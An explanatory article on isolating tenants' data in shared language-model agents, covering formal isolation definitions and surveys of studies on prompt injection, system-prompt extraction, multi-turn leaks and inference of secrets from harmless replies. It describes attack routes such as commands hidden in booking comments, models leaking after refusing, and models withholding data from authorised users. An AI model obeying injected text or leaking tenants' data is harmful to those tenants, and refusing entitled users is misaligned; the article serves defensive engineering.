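# Keeping tenants' data apart in shared language model agents: identity, architecture, behavioural checks and audit

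## What it means to isolate one tenant's data from another's

Multitenancy is an arrangement in which one running copy of a software product serves many customer organisations, called tenants. Each tenant's staff expect to see only their own records, although the same program, often with a single database behind it, handles every customer's records. The idea goes back to the time-sharing mainframes of the 1960s. It saves money because the vendor updates one installation instead of hundreds, and many customers split the overhead of the same servers. But customers no longer have separate machines to keep their data apart, so somebody has to design that separation and keep it working.

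A vendor can store most tenant data in a separate database for each tenant, in one database with a separate set of tables for each tenant, or in shared tables with a column that records which tenant each row belongs to. Shared tables cost the least per customer but carry the most risk, since a single query without a filter on the tenant column returns everyone's rows. The goal under all of these designs is tenant isolation. *Enforcing tenant isolation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines this as a provider's policies preventing any tenant from accessing another tenant's resources, in AI agents as in other shared systems.

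An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a database lookup, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. According to AWS's *Focus area 3*, an agent business without multitenancy becomes brittle and costly to operate, and the language model adds an expense of its own. *Securing the Agent* (2026) explains that giving each of N tenants a private copy of each of M models would require N × M deployments, while sharing the models would require only M. For 200 hotels and three models, that is 600 deployments instead of three. The paper proposes sharing the model and controlling what enters it, on the grounds that the model needs no isolation of its own if only authorised documents reach its input. This holds as long as nobody trains the shared model on a tenant's data.

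In a simple example, a vendor runs one assistant for many hotels, each a separate tenant. Ana works at the front desk of hotel A. Ben manages hotels A, B and C for three different owners. Hotel D has another owner, and neither Ana nor Ben works with it. In access control terms, Ana and Ben are principals, the authenticated people on whose behalf the assistant acts. Each has an entitlement, the full set of tenants whose data that person may read. Ana's is {A} and Ben's is {A, B, C}. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart, a commercial hotel-management service that keeps its customers' rows in shared tables. Most logins there can reach few properties, while those of portfolio operators like Ben can reach many more.

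### The path of one request

Ana asks the agent which guests arrive today and whether any of them has asked for something special. Before the model receives her question, the vendor's software adds other text. This includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may contain a prompt rule such as "never reveal another hotel's data". It includes the agent's memory, which consists of notes the software saved from earlier conversations, and descriptions of the available tools. The software may also search hotel A's documents and add the passages that match the question, a step known as retrieval.

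The model then produces a tool call, such as a reservations lookup for today's date. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a server lists each tool's name and argument schema, and the model fills in the arguments. The server runs the lookup, and the rows it returns are added to what the model has already received. The model may then call another tool, reply to Ana or, if it has an email tool, write to someone else.

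Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, condense the loop into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The agent's next action is aₜ, the language model is f, and p is the user's prompt. Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is the memory, in which Siu and colleagues include the system prompt. The ~ means that the software draws the action at random from probabilities the model computes, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. To judge whether an action was legitimate, Siu and colleagues also need the current state of the external systems the agent works on, the list of authenticated users and system processes, and a graph of who may access what. None of these is an input to f. For example, the server has Ana's login on file, but the model receives that information only if somebody writes it into the text.

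All of these inputs reach the model as one stream, the context window. Markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the markers are part of the stream too. Baig and colleagues point out that a model's input contains no built-in separation between instructions and data, so a sentence in a retrieved document can influence the model as much as the operator's rules can. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines agents in which successive tool calls leave their output in the same context, with no deliberate policy to keep one call's data away from the next. If Ben asks about hotel B and then about hotel A in one conversation, details of B's guests may still be in the context window while the model works on A.

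Prompt injection exploits the single stream. It is any text, from a user or a retrieved source, that gets the model to follow instructions its operator did not intend. Ana could try it directly by telling the assistant to ignore its rules and list hotel B's rates. A stranger without a login could try it indirectly by writing a similar command in the comments field of a booking, which the assistant reads when Ana asks about arrivals.

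Some instructions inside documents are legitimate. If a guest writes "please put a cot in the room", the hotel wants the assistant to act on it. Siu and colleagues therefore set two conditions for indirect injection: the instruction behind an action comes from an unauthenticated source, and the action does not serve the task that the user set. The cot request meets only the first condition, while a command to email out the guest list meets both. Siu and colleagues define direct injection as a request from an authenticated user that conflicts with the operator's instructions. Applying these definitions requires knowing which words in the context caused an action, which they list as an open research problem.

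### Three ways for data to go astray

An unentitled read occurs when Ana receives data from hotel B, where she does not work. For example, she asks for today's arrivals and the list includes hotel B's guests. This is what most people mean by a leak between tenants. It would also be an unentitled read if Ben received anything from hotel D.

A mix-up occurs when Ben is working on hotel A and the assistant shows him hotel B's data. Suppose he asks for help with a complaint from a guest named Haddad at hotel A, and the assistant pulls up a different Haddad, who stayed at hotel B. Ben is allowed to read both records, so this breaks no access rule. But he may reply to one guest with the other's details. The assistant has also used B's data for work on hotel A, although B's owner gave Ben access in order to run hotel B.

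An onward leak occurs when the agent writes a message that passes A's data to B's staff. For example, Ben asks the assistant to send hotel B's night manager a note about staffing. Earlier in the conversation, the assistant read hotel A's payroll, which Ben is allowed to see. The note includes a line about what A pays its night staff, which the night manager is not allowed to see.

An attacker can cause any of these. If the attacker gets the assistant to use Ben's broad access for somebody who lacks it, security researchers call the assistant a confused deputy. A mistake by the model can have the same effect.

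### Non-interference

Computer scientists defined isolation on shared machines long before language models existed. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, described the ideal as a shared system whose behaviour each user cannot distinguish from that of a private machine. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced non-interference, under which nothing that one group of users does affects what another group sees.

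They model the system as a machine that changes state as users issue commands. Let w be any history of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after that history. For a group of users G, let w − G be the same history with every command by a member of G struck out. Then G does not interfere with a group H exactly when

out(w, u) = out(w − G, u) for every history w and every user u in H.

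A group is isolated when it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it.

For the unentitled read, let G be the staff of hotel B, who typed in B's bookings. Removing their commands removes the bookings, and if that changes Ana's screen, B has interfered with her. The onward leak also fails the test, because the night manager's note would read differently if A's staff had never entered a payroll. The test also catches interference when no record passes between hotels. For example, if the vendor's search engine ranks results by how rare a word is across all hotels' documents, an upload by hotel B can reorder Ana's results even though she never sees B's text.

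The mix-up is less clear-cut, because it depends on whether the policy treats Ben as one user or several. Ben manages hotel B, so any sensible policy lets B's staff affect what he sees. But Goguen and Meseguer allow their "users" to stand for processes as well as people. If the policy counts Ben's session on hotel A as one user and his session on hotel B as another, it can forbid B's staff from having any effect on the session for A, which makes the mix-up a violation.

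Full isolation also forbids things the hotels want. If hotel A has no rooms left tonight, Ben may ask the assistant to warn hotel B that some of A's guests are coming over, and that warning depends on A's data just as the payroll line does. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) covers policies under which information may pass between two parties only through a named intermediary. One of his examples is an encryption controller, in which messages travel from the plaintext side to the network side only through the encryption unit or, for message headers, a bypass. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediary must do is a separate problem. In Ben's case that is the whole problem, because a policy that lets A's data reach B through his session allows the unwanted payroll line as well as the warning.

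Goguen and Meseguer leave out authentication, so if Ana has stolen a password from B's staff, the machine treats her as a member of that staff. They also leave out cases where a user infers secrets from information they may legitimately see. Their definition doesn't cover data that the vendor loaded before anyone issued a command, unless the load itself counts as a command.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input by chance, so comparing single outputs from two runs cannot show whether secret data affected them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for agent programs, therefore defines non-interference in terms of probabilities. Its definition ignores what an observer might learn from whether a run finishes. Secret data must still have no effect on the probabilities of what an observer sees, so a safeguard that works only most of the time does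 not meet the requirement.

### Scope confinement

Baig and colleagues set a more modest goal, one that a database can enforce. Write E(p) for the entitlement of principal p, Rows(t) for the rows that belong to tenant t, and σ for any sequence of tool calls in p's session. Scope confinement holds when, for every p and every σ,

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t in E(p).

In words, every row that a tool returns belongs to a tenant in the principal's entitlement. This is demanding because it must hold for every σ. Baig and colleagues require it to hold even when the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, so it does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

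Ana's entitlement is {A}, so no tool can return a row from hotel B to her session, and neither she nor Ben can reach hotel D. Scope confinement does not separate the hotels within Ben's entitlement. If a row from B arrives while he works on A, the property still holds, because B is also one of his tenants. It holds even when an attacker causes the mix-up, so one hidden command in a guest's email can draw on data from all three hotels. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing scope confinement as the strongest goal available without also restricting which of a principal's tenants the agent may act for in a session. They handle that restriction separately, with a role check that denies sensitive tools to low-privilege logins, but this check does not tie Ben's session to hotel A.

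The definition does not cover the onward leak. Scope confinement restricts only the rows that tools return, not what the agent writes afterwards, and the payroll rows were properly returned to Ben's session. The definition also takes E(p) as given, so if an administrator adds Ana to hotel B's group by mistake, the system will still satisfy the definition if it confines her to the wrong set of hotels.

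A definition that covers the onward leak has to account for where the agent sends data. Siu and colleagues define cross-context information leakage using a permission graph R, which contains the pair (s, s′) when information from source s may go to destination s′. Suppose an action sends content x to some destinations, and let L(x) be the set of sources from which x derives. The action leaks if R lacks the pair (s, s′) for at least one source s in L(x) and one of those destinations s′. The payroll line derives from hotel A, the night manager works for hotel B, and R contains no pair that joins them, so the note is a leak. The mix-up passes this test, as it passes scope confinement, because R permits B's records to go to Ben.

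L(x) is hard to compute. After a model turns a payroll table into half a sentence, computing L(x) means tracing that half-sentence back to hotel A, and Siu and colleagues regard such tracing through a neural network as unsolved. Some systems approximate it with flow labels, which are tags that record which tenants a piece of data came from and who may receive it. The framework also assumes that one agent acts for one authenticated user, and Siu and colleagues concede that it does not fully cover an agent that serves several principals.

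### Where failures begin, and where controls go

To locate a failure on the request path, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, divide an agent system at five boundaries:

- user–agent, where a user's text should remain a request and not acquire the authority of the operator's instructions;
- agent–tool, where tools should extend what the agent can do without steering how it decides;
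- agent–execution, where something should still be able to check or block a decision before it has effects;
- agent–agent, where a message from one agent should count as a contribution and not as a command to the others;
- system–environment, where web pages, emails and documents should remain observations.

Each boundary has a contract that limits the trust, authority, capability and stored state that may cross it. A transfer across the boundary is a violation only if it exceeds the contract. When a failure involves several boundaries, Jing and colleagues assign it to the earliest one violated. If a guest's email contains a hidden command, and Ben's assistant then looks up hotel B and emails out the result, the failure belongs to the system–environment boundary, although the harm occurs later, when the assistant sends the email. None of the five boundaries separates one customer from another.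 Hotel B's data can enter Ben's work on hotel A through a tool result, a retrieved document or another agent's message, so in a shared service each contract must also specify the tenant.

Providers can place controls in four layers. The credential the agent uses to reach data limits which hotels' data it can read. The system around the model, including database filters and separate search indexes and machines, determines what data can reach the context window and where it can go next. Behavioural checks examine the agent's tool calls and replies while it runs and stop those that look wrong. Audit records let an investigator establish afterwards who received whose data.

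Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a similar spread of controls. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they want companies to filter data by the user's permissions before it reaches the model, have a policy engine check each tool call, and write every prompt, call and response to storage that nobody can alter.

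Some of these controls, such as a prompt rule or a trained classifier that flags suspicious text, are probabilistic, meaning they succeed at some rate. Testing can estimate that rate, but Baig and colleagues stress that no number of passed trials shows a failure to be impossible. A deterministic control is ordinary code that computes its answer from inputs the model cannot alter, for instance by comparing the tenant column of a row with the hotels listed in a signed login token. It can still be wrong, because the code may have a bug or the token may list the wrong hotel, but it then fails in the same way each time, for a reason an engineer can find.

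The condition about inputs is easy to overlook. Suppose the model fills in the hotel number for a lookup tool, and the server checks that number against the user's entitlement. If Ben has no access to hotel D and the model enters D, the check always rejects the request. If Ben is working on hotel A and the model enters B, which he can also access, the check passes and Ben gets the wrong guest list. The check is therefore a deterministic control against unentitled reads, but it does not prevent mix-ups between hotels the user is entitled to see.

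## Why an instruction to keep data confidential is not a guarantee

The cheapest way to keep hotel B's records from Ana is a prompt rule such as "never reveal another hotel's data". The vendor doesn't have to touch the database, and in everyday use the model mostly complies. A guarantee asks for more, because the rule would have to hold for every input and on every run. The case that no prompt rule can do this rests on five claims:

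- The rule reaches the model through the same channel as everybody else's text, including an attacker's.
- Only training makes the model rank the rule above that other text.
- The software draws the model's output at random, so one input can lead to different results.
- An attacker can choose the input.
- Vendors replace their models, and each new model has had different training.

If the claims hold, a model will not always follow a prompt rule, and how often it does depends on who is typing and can change with every release. The claims differ in importance, and some have much better evidence than others.

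### One channel for rules and requests

SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which somebody types a fragment of database code into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent it by sending the query and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no such separation between instructions and data. It describes the usual remedies (detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions, marking which text is data) as attempts to impose one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the post's author as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or piece of a word). He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt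 injection.

Prompt rules cannot fully rely on the markers that label whose text is whose in the context window. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a passage outweighed its label in determining which speaker a model attributes it to. They measured this with probes that read the model's internal state. They then planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning in user messages and tool results. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with close to zero for the baselines. Before the model had produced any of its reply, the degree of confusion measured by the probes predicted whether an attack would succeed.

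A shared service also needs a label for which customer is speaking. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the chat interfaces they tested have a single user role, so when several people share a conversation, developers have to write each person's name into the text. They tried three ways of writing the names, and the choice made little difference to how well models protected data. In all three, though, the speaker's identity is a string in the context window. Unlike Ana's login on the server, which she cannot change by typing, it can be imitated by anybody who types "this message comes from the manager of hotel B".

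### A learned order of priority

Developers expect a model to rank the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above retrieved documents. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) attribute this order to training. They cite Wallace and colleagues (2024), who found that models often gave the developer's text no more priority than a stranger's, and that training on conflicting instructions helped. Researchers have to test how firmly a trained model keeps the order, because nobody can tell by inspecting the model.

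Serpa and colleagues ran a test named Nevan on 363 models listed by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it to anyone in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code through ordinary chat messages. The researchers counted a success only when the exact code appeared in a reply.

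The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models and failed with 50. The researchers discarded the other 17 because they returned errors, for example because a model produced only audio, was no longer available or required an age check. Without those 17, the success rate was 86%. Most of the successful attempts took a single message. Many requested a routine text task whose result would include the code, rather than asking for the code outright. In 170 of 300 successes (the 296 plus four models released later), the request involved a language other than English, most often French. This does not show that French is especially effective, because the agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once it had revealed the code.

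These results show that failures occur, but not how often. Serpa and colleagues counted a model after one success, however many attempts that took, and did not repeat attempts to measure how often each one worked. A model that reveals the code once in 50 conversations is therefore counted the same as one that always reveals it. The code was also meaningless, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would guard a guest's card number more carefully. Human steering also affected the results, although the agent added 59 successes while running alone for about five and a half hours. On the other hand, partial or paraphrased leaks did not count, so the test may have missed some failures.

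The secret also sat in the system prompt itself, whereas another hotel's bookings would normally reach the model through a tool, so the study applies most directly to what vendors write into that prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit project on software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If the hotel vendor's system prompt contains a database password, a leak can expose every tenant. Leaking a prompt that contains only the rule about other hotels' data does little harm, but the vendor still cannot rely on that rule to stop Ana from reading hotel B's bookings. Serpa and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing important behaviour outside the model.

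A model's learned habits can conflict with a written rule even without an attack. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave junior staff the highest authority and stated in the prompt that authority depended on responsibility for the task, not job title. Three of the four models performed equally well with or without this change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on a habit of deferring to senior titles.

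### Several users over several turns

Yang and colleagues also tested a rule close to the one a shared service needs. Their system prompt names a protected resource, lists the people who may read it, and instructs the model to give them everything and refuse everyone else. Another language model simulates users who talk to the assistant for up to ten rounds. In some conditions, the unauthorised users falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role. The test covers 216 scenarios and 26 models. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who obtain nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

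| Model | Privacy score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Only GLM-5.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored above 90 on both measures. The models with nearly perfect privacy scores failed about four in ten authorised users. An assistant like that would keep hotel B's guest list from Ana, but it would often withhold hotel A's, which she is allowed to see.

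Privacy scores tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 at its first response to 77.8 at its last, by which point 36% of Sonnet 4.5's conversations had included a leak. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user, then gave him a session identifier after he changed his story, while still saying it could not allow access to the vault. Testing one question per conversation would miss failures like these.

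Adding policy text to a prompt can make a model worse at applying the policy. Yang and colleagues tried two treatments on a task in which users of different rank give conflicting instructions. They did not test for leaks. The first treatment was a more thorough prompt that listed users' authenticated identities and ranks and gave a procedure for resolving conflicts. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, while the changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were within the margin of error. The second treatment deleted every lower-ranking request before the model received the text. GPT-4o-mini gained 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B lost 5.2, which was within the margin of error. This filter worked from the correct answers, so no real service could run it as it stood.

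In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how adding a reminder affects disclosure. Their agents have memory, files and tools, and each works for one person across several communities, such as a health support group and a workplace. In each of 208 scenarios, somebody tries to get protected information to a person who is not allowed to have it. The researchers ran DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in two harnesses, the software that runs a model in a loop, and opened each run with the same reminder to respect community boundaries. With the OpenClaw harness, the reminder reduced the share of scenarios with a privacy violation from 82.7% to 58.7%. With the Hermes harness, the share stayed at 96.2%. In the transcripts, some OpenClaw refusals repeated protected details, and early Hermes refusals could weaken after repeated requests, which may explain why violations remained.

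Chen and colleagues also changed the communities partway through some scenarios, for example by removing a member or ending a relationship between two groups. In 19% of the 795 failures they classified after such changes, the agent still acted on a permission that had ended. If Ben stops managing hotel C, the vendor can update the list of hotels in his prompt, but the agent's memory may still contain notes and half-finished tasks from before the change.

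### What a clean test can show

At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. In ordinary sampling, the software turns the scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next, including the first piece of a hotel B guest's name. However, many services discard the least likely tokens, and a token that is kept can still be too unlikely to matter. The formula alone is therefore weak evidence about real leaks.

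A vendor can also switch off random sampling so that the model always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same input then always gives the same output. The instruction is still not a guarantee, because an input that causes a leak will now cause it on every run. The compliance rate becomes a share of inputs instead of a share of runs. The claim about random sampling is therefore the least important of the five, and the others don't depend on it.

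Testing can estimate a rate. Suppose p is the chance that a request causes a leak, and a tester sends n requests drawn at random from the mix that the service will receive. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no leak at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A vendor that runs 33 trials and sees no leak can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 9%. Experiments that spread their trials over many conditions have wide bounds for each one. Baig and colleagues, for example, divided 373 trials among three arms and eight model configurations. If they divided them evenly, each combination had about 15 trials, and seeing no leak in those would rule out only rates above 18%.

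Even a low leak rate matters when a shared service handles many requests. At one leak in 100,000 requests, a service with a million requests a month should expect ten leaks a month, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a month without any. To show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a leak. For a 95% chance of a year without a leak, the rate would have to be about 1 in 234 million. Showing this would take about 700 million clean trials, which no vendor is likely to run for each version of its prompt.

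### When an attacker picks the input

The 3/n bound holds for requests drawn at random from the mix the service will receive, so it does not cover inputs an attacker chooses. If p(x) is the chance that input x causes a leak, random testing estimates the average of p(x) over ordinary requests, but an attacker looks for the input with the largest p(x).

Suppose one request in ten million uses a wording that causes a leak half the time. That wording then causes a leak in 1 in 20 million requests on average, so a test of 300,000 random requests has about a 1.5% chance of revealing the problem. An attacker who finds the wording needs two tries on average to cause a leak, and can keep using it. More random testing does little to protect the vendor, because the attacker's requests come from a different distribution.

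Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's leak rate depended on who took part in the conversation, even when the attacks were the same. The model leaked nothing in 216 conversations that included both authorised and unauthorised users. Treated as random trials, those conversations give an upper bound of 1.4% on the leak rate. When the same scenarios were rerun with only one person speaking, using the same system prompt and scripted attacks, GPT-5.2 leaked protected content in 32% of its conversations with the attacker. Its service to authorised users also rose, from 60% to nearly 100%, so it seems to have been more cautious in general when other users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less when alone with the attacker. A hotel assistant normally talks to one person at a time, so a vendor that had tested GPT-5.2 only in group conversations would have underestimated its leak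 rate.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to find bad inputs, which the security company Gray Swan AI and its partners ran in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 leading models, in 44 simulated workplaces with made-up tools. In one example, a medical version of the hotel case, a user gets an assistant to look up another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from government AI safety institutes handled appeals.

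More than 62,000 attempts led an agent to break its stated policy. Attempts to breach confidentiality succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when the participant attacked through the chat, and in 29.8% when the participant hid the attack in material the agent would read, such as a document or log entry. The combined rate was 17.1%. A stranger could use the second route by writing in the comments field of a booking. These rates are averages over models and over participants of very different skill, so they are a poor guide to how often the best attacker would succeed or how vulnerable any particular model is.

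An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If each session had an independent 7.8% chance of success, ten sessions would give a 56% chance of at least one leak. Real attempts are not independent, since a bad idea may fail every time and a participant can learn from each reply. The organisers replayed 4,700 of the strongest attacks against 19 models, counting policy violations of every kind. With one attempt, models broke policy in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and with ten attempts most models were close to 100%. The organisers chose attacks that had already worked, so these figures reflect the risk from an attacker with a good collection of attacks, not from an average user.

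Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same provider. The paper found little consistent link between a model's capability and its resistance. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to break. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier and have been replaced by newer ones, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current products.

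### New releases and new test results

A model upgrade can change whether a confidentiality instruction works. In Nevan's tests, GPT-5 kept the code secret, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it, and GPT-5.5 kept it secret again. A vendor that had tested its prompt on GPT-5 and then moved to GPT-5.1 would have lost protection it had reason to rely on. Yang and colleagues found that privacy rose from 77.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 91.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, while utility fell from 97.5 to 84.1.

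After a model upgrade, the 3/n calculation starts again from zero, because clean trials of the old model don't count as trials of the new one. The vendor may not choose when this happens, since Serpa and colleagues note that the same model name can later lead to a different version. Changing the harness has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash violated privacy in 53% of scenarios under OpenClaw and 77% under Hermes.

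### The case for relying on the rule

The best evidence in favour of prompt rules comes from the newest models. The 50 that kept Nevan's code secret include Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and Grok 4.7 from xAI. After the easier models had all failed, the researcher and the agent held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the remaining models, and got one more code. A vendor that runs small tests with blatant requests on such a model may well see no leak. Some of the worst figures above also come from models that few vendors would now choose.

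Supporters can add that people make mistakes too. A hotel receptionist may give a guest's room number to a confident caller, yet hotels still consider a confidentiality policy worth having. If a model errs less often than a receptionist, it seems odd to reject its confidentiality instruction for being imperfect.

The newer models have improved, but their clean results depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol kept Nevan's code secret and scored 99.9 for privacy in Yang and colleagues' scenarios. In Chen and colleagues' scenarios, where it had files, memory and tools and did not receive the extra reminder, it disclosed protected information in 41% of cases under the Codex harness and 55% under Hermes. Under Hermes, the violation rate was 10% when commands were hidden in documents and 85% when the attack combined several file and workflow steps that each looked reasonable. Nevan used none of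 these routes. Its attacker was a single agent configuration, most of its attempts were one message long, and Serpa and colleagues do not claim that the 50 holdouts are secure.

A model told to keep data confidential differs from hotel staff given the same instruction, because hotels also limit which records staff can open. Ana's login doesn't open hotel B's bookings, so the hotel doesn't rely on her discretion to protect them. If somebody talks her into helping, she can reveal only what she can reach. A model with access to every hotel's data and a rule against revealing it is like a receptionist whose login opens the bookings of every hotel in the chain.

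Models also fail differently from people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, separates capability, which is succeeding under given conditions, from reliability, which is succeeding consistently over repeated trials. It lists ways in which models are unreliable and people usually are not, including sensitivity to small changes of wording and losing track of a task in long contexts. Models can also share the same failures. An attacker has to persuade each human receptionist separately, but if 200 hotels use the same model with the same prompt, a wording that works at one will probably work at the rest, and trying it takes almost no effort.

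A prompt rule is still worth writing. It takes little effort, and in Chen and colleagues' OpenClaw runs the added reminder removed more than a quarter of the violations. But the rule doesn't limit the harm when it fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports advice to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and to consider whether a system should use a language model at all if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For a hotel vendor, reducing the impact means keeping hotel B's rows out of Ana's session, so that no wording can extract them from it.

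## Leakage from a model that obeys its instruction

Suppose a vendor has a model that always obeys its system prompt. All customers share that prompt, and it contains notes on every one of them, including the four-digit code for hotel B's staff entrance, along with a rule to keep the code private. The model refuses to give Ana the code, whatever she types. She might still be able to work it out, because the model's other replies can depend on it.

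A reply discloses a secret if it states, paraphrases or clearly implies it. A secret influences a reply if a different secret would have changed the reply or its probability. A reply can vary with a secret it never mentions, and Serpa and colleagues noticed that even refusals did so in one of their models. A prompt rule forbids only disclosure, whereas non-interference also forbids influence, because it requires that one party's secret data have no effect on what another party observes.

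Most tests of confidentiality search the reply for the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports separately whether the protected value reached the model and whether it appeared in the reply. When a prompt rule was the only protection, the value reached the model on every trial, including those in which a user made an ordinary request and the agent served it correctly. Under attack, one of the nine configurations leaked in 47 of 60 attacks, but three leaked nothing in their replies, so a test of replies alone would have found no problem with those three.

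### Guessing a number from harmless replies

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) measured influence through a game. A challenger places a secret in a model's context and tells the model to keep it private. An adversary sends ordinary requests, sees only the text of the replies, and guesses some fact about the secret. The adversary knows which model it faces and can study it beforehand with secrets of its own. In the experiments, the researchers trained a small language model, the decoder, on the target model's replies to make the guesses.

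The researchers played this game with eight commercial models, using random numbers as secrets. They also asked each model for the secret outright 20 times, and the models refused all 160 requests. By the calculation in the previous section, 20 refusals per model rule out only direct leak rates above about 14%, but the decoder didn't need direct leaks.

| Length of the secret | Best recovery from ordinary replies | Chance |
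|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits |

These results are best cases because, for each model and length, the researchers report the kind of request and the decoder that recovered the most. Requests answered with many numbers revealed far more than open-ended requests, which revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret.

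The secret can also leak through parts of a reply other than its numbers. Fairoze and colleagues ran a further test with a one-digit secret and 178 prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot, and deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining text still identified Claude Opus 4.6's digit 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the most informative feature was the length of the reply. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance, so the method itself was not producing the result.

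*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports the same kind of leak using a different method, in which the adversary sends harmless questions and uses a weaker model as a stand-in for the target. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that handle both images and text.

### Avoidance as a signal

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the order to protect a value is what gives it away. They call the mechanism suppression and measure it by

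S = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is the share of the numbers in the model's replies that equal the secret. P(uniform) is the share expected if every number of that length were equally likely, which is 1 in 100 for two digits. S is 1 if the model never produces the secret and 0 if it produces it as often as chance would. GPT-5.4 scored 0.69, so the secret appeared at about a third of the chance rate. Somebody who knows the model's habits can look for such a gap to work out the secret.

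Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leak and those that hardly do. The order among the models that leak is unclear, since Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more. A test that put several numbers of the same length in the context, only one of them protected, gives better evidence. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance on four of six models, and never did better than chance on the other two.

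If suppression is the cause, a sterner instruction could increase leakage. The researchers compared five wordings on two-digit secrets. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 64% of digits right under a long formal policy and 5% under a one-line request to keep the number private, where guessing would get 10%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 62% and 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about two thirds of digits under every wording. The researchers tested the decoder on ten secrets it had not trained on, and they trained it under only one of the five wordings. Its poor scores under the others may partly reflect a bad fit to those wordings, so they don't show that a short instruction is safe.

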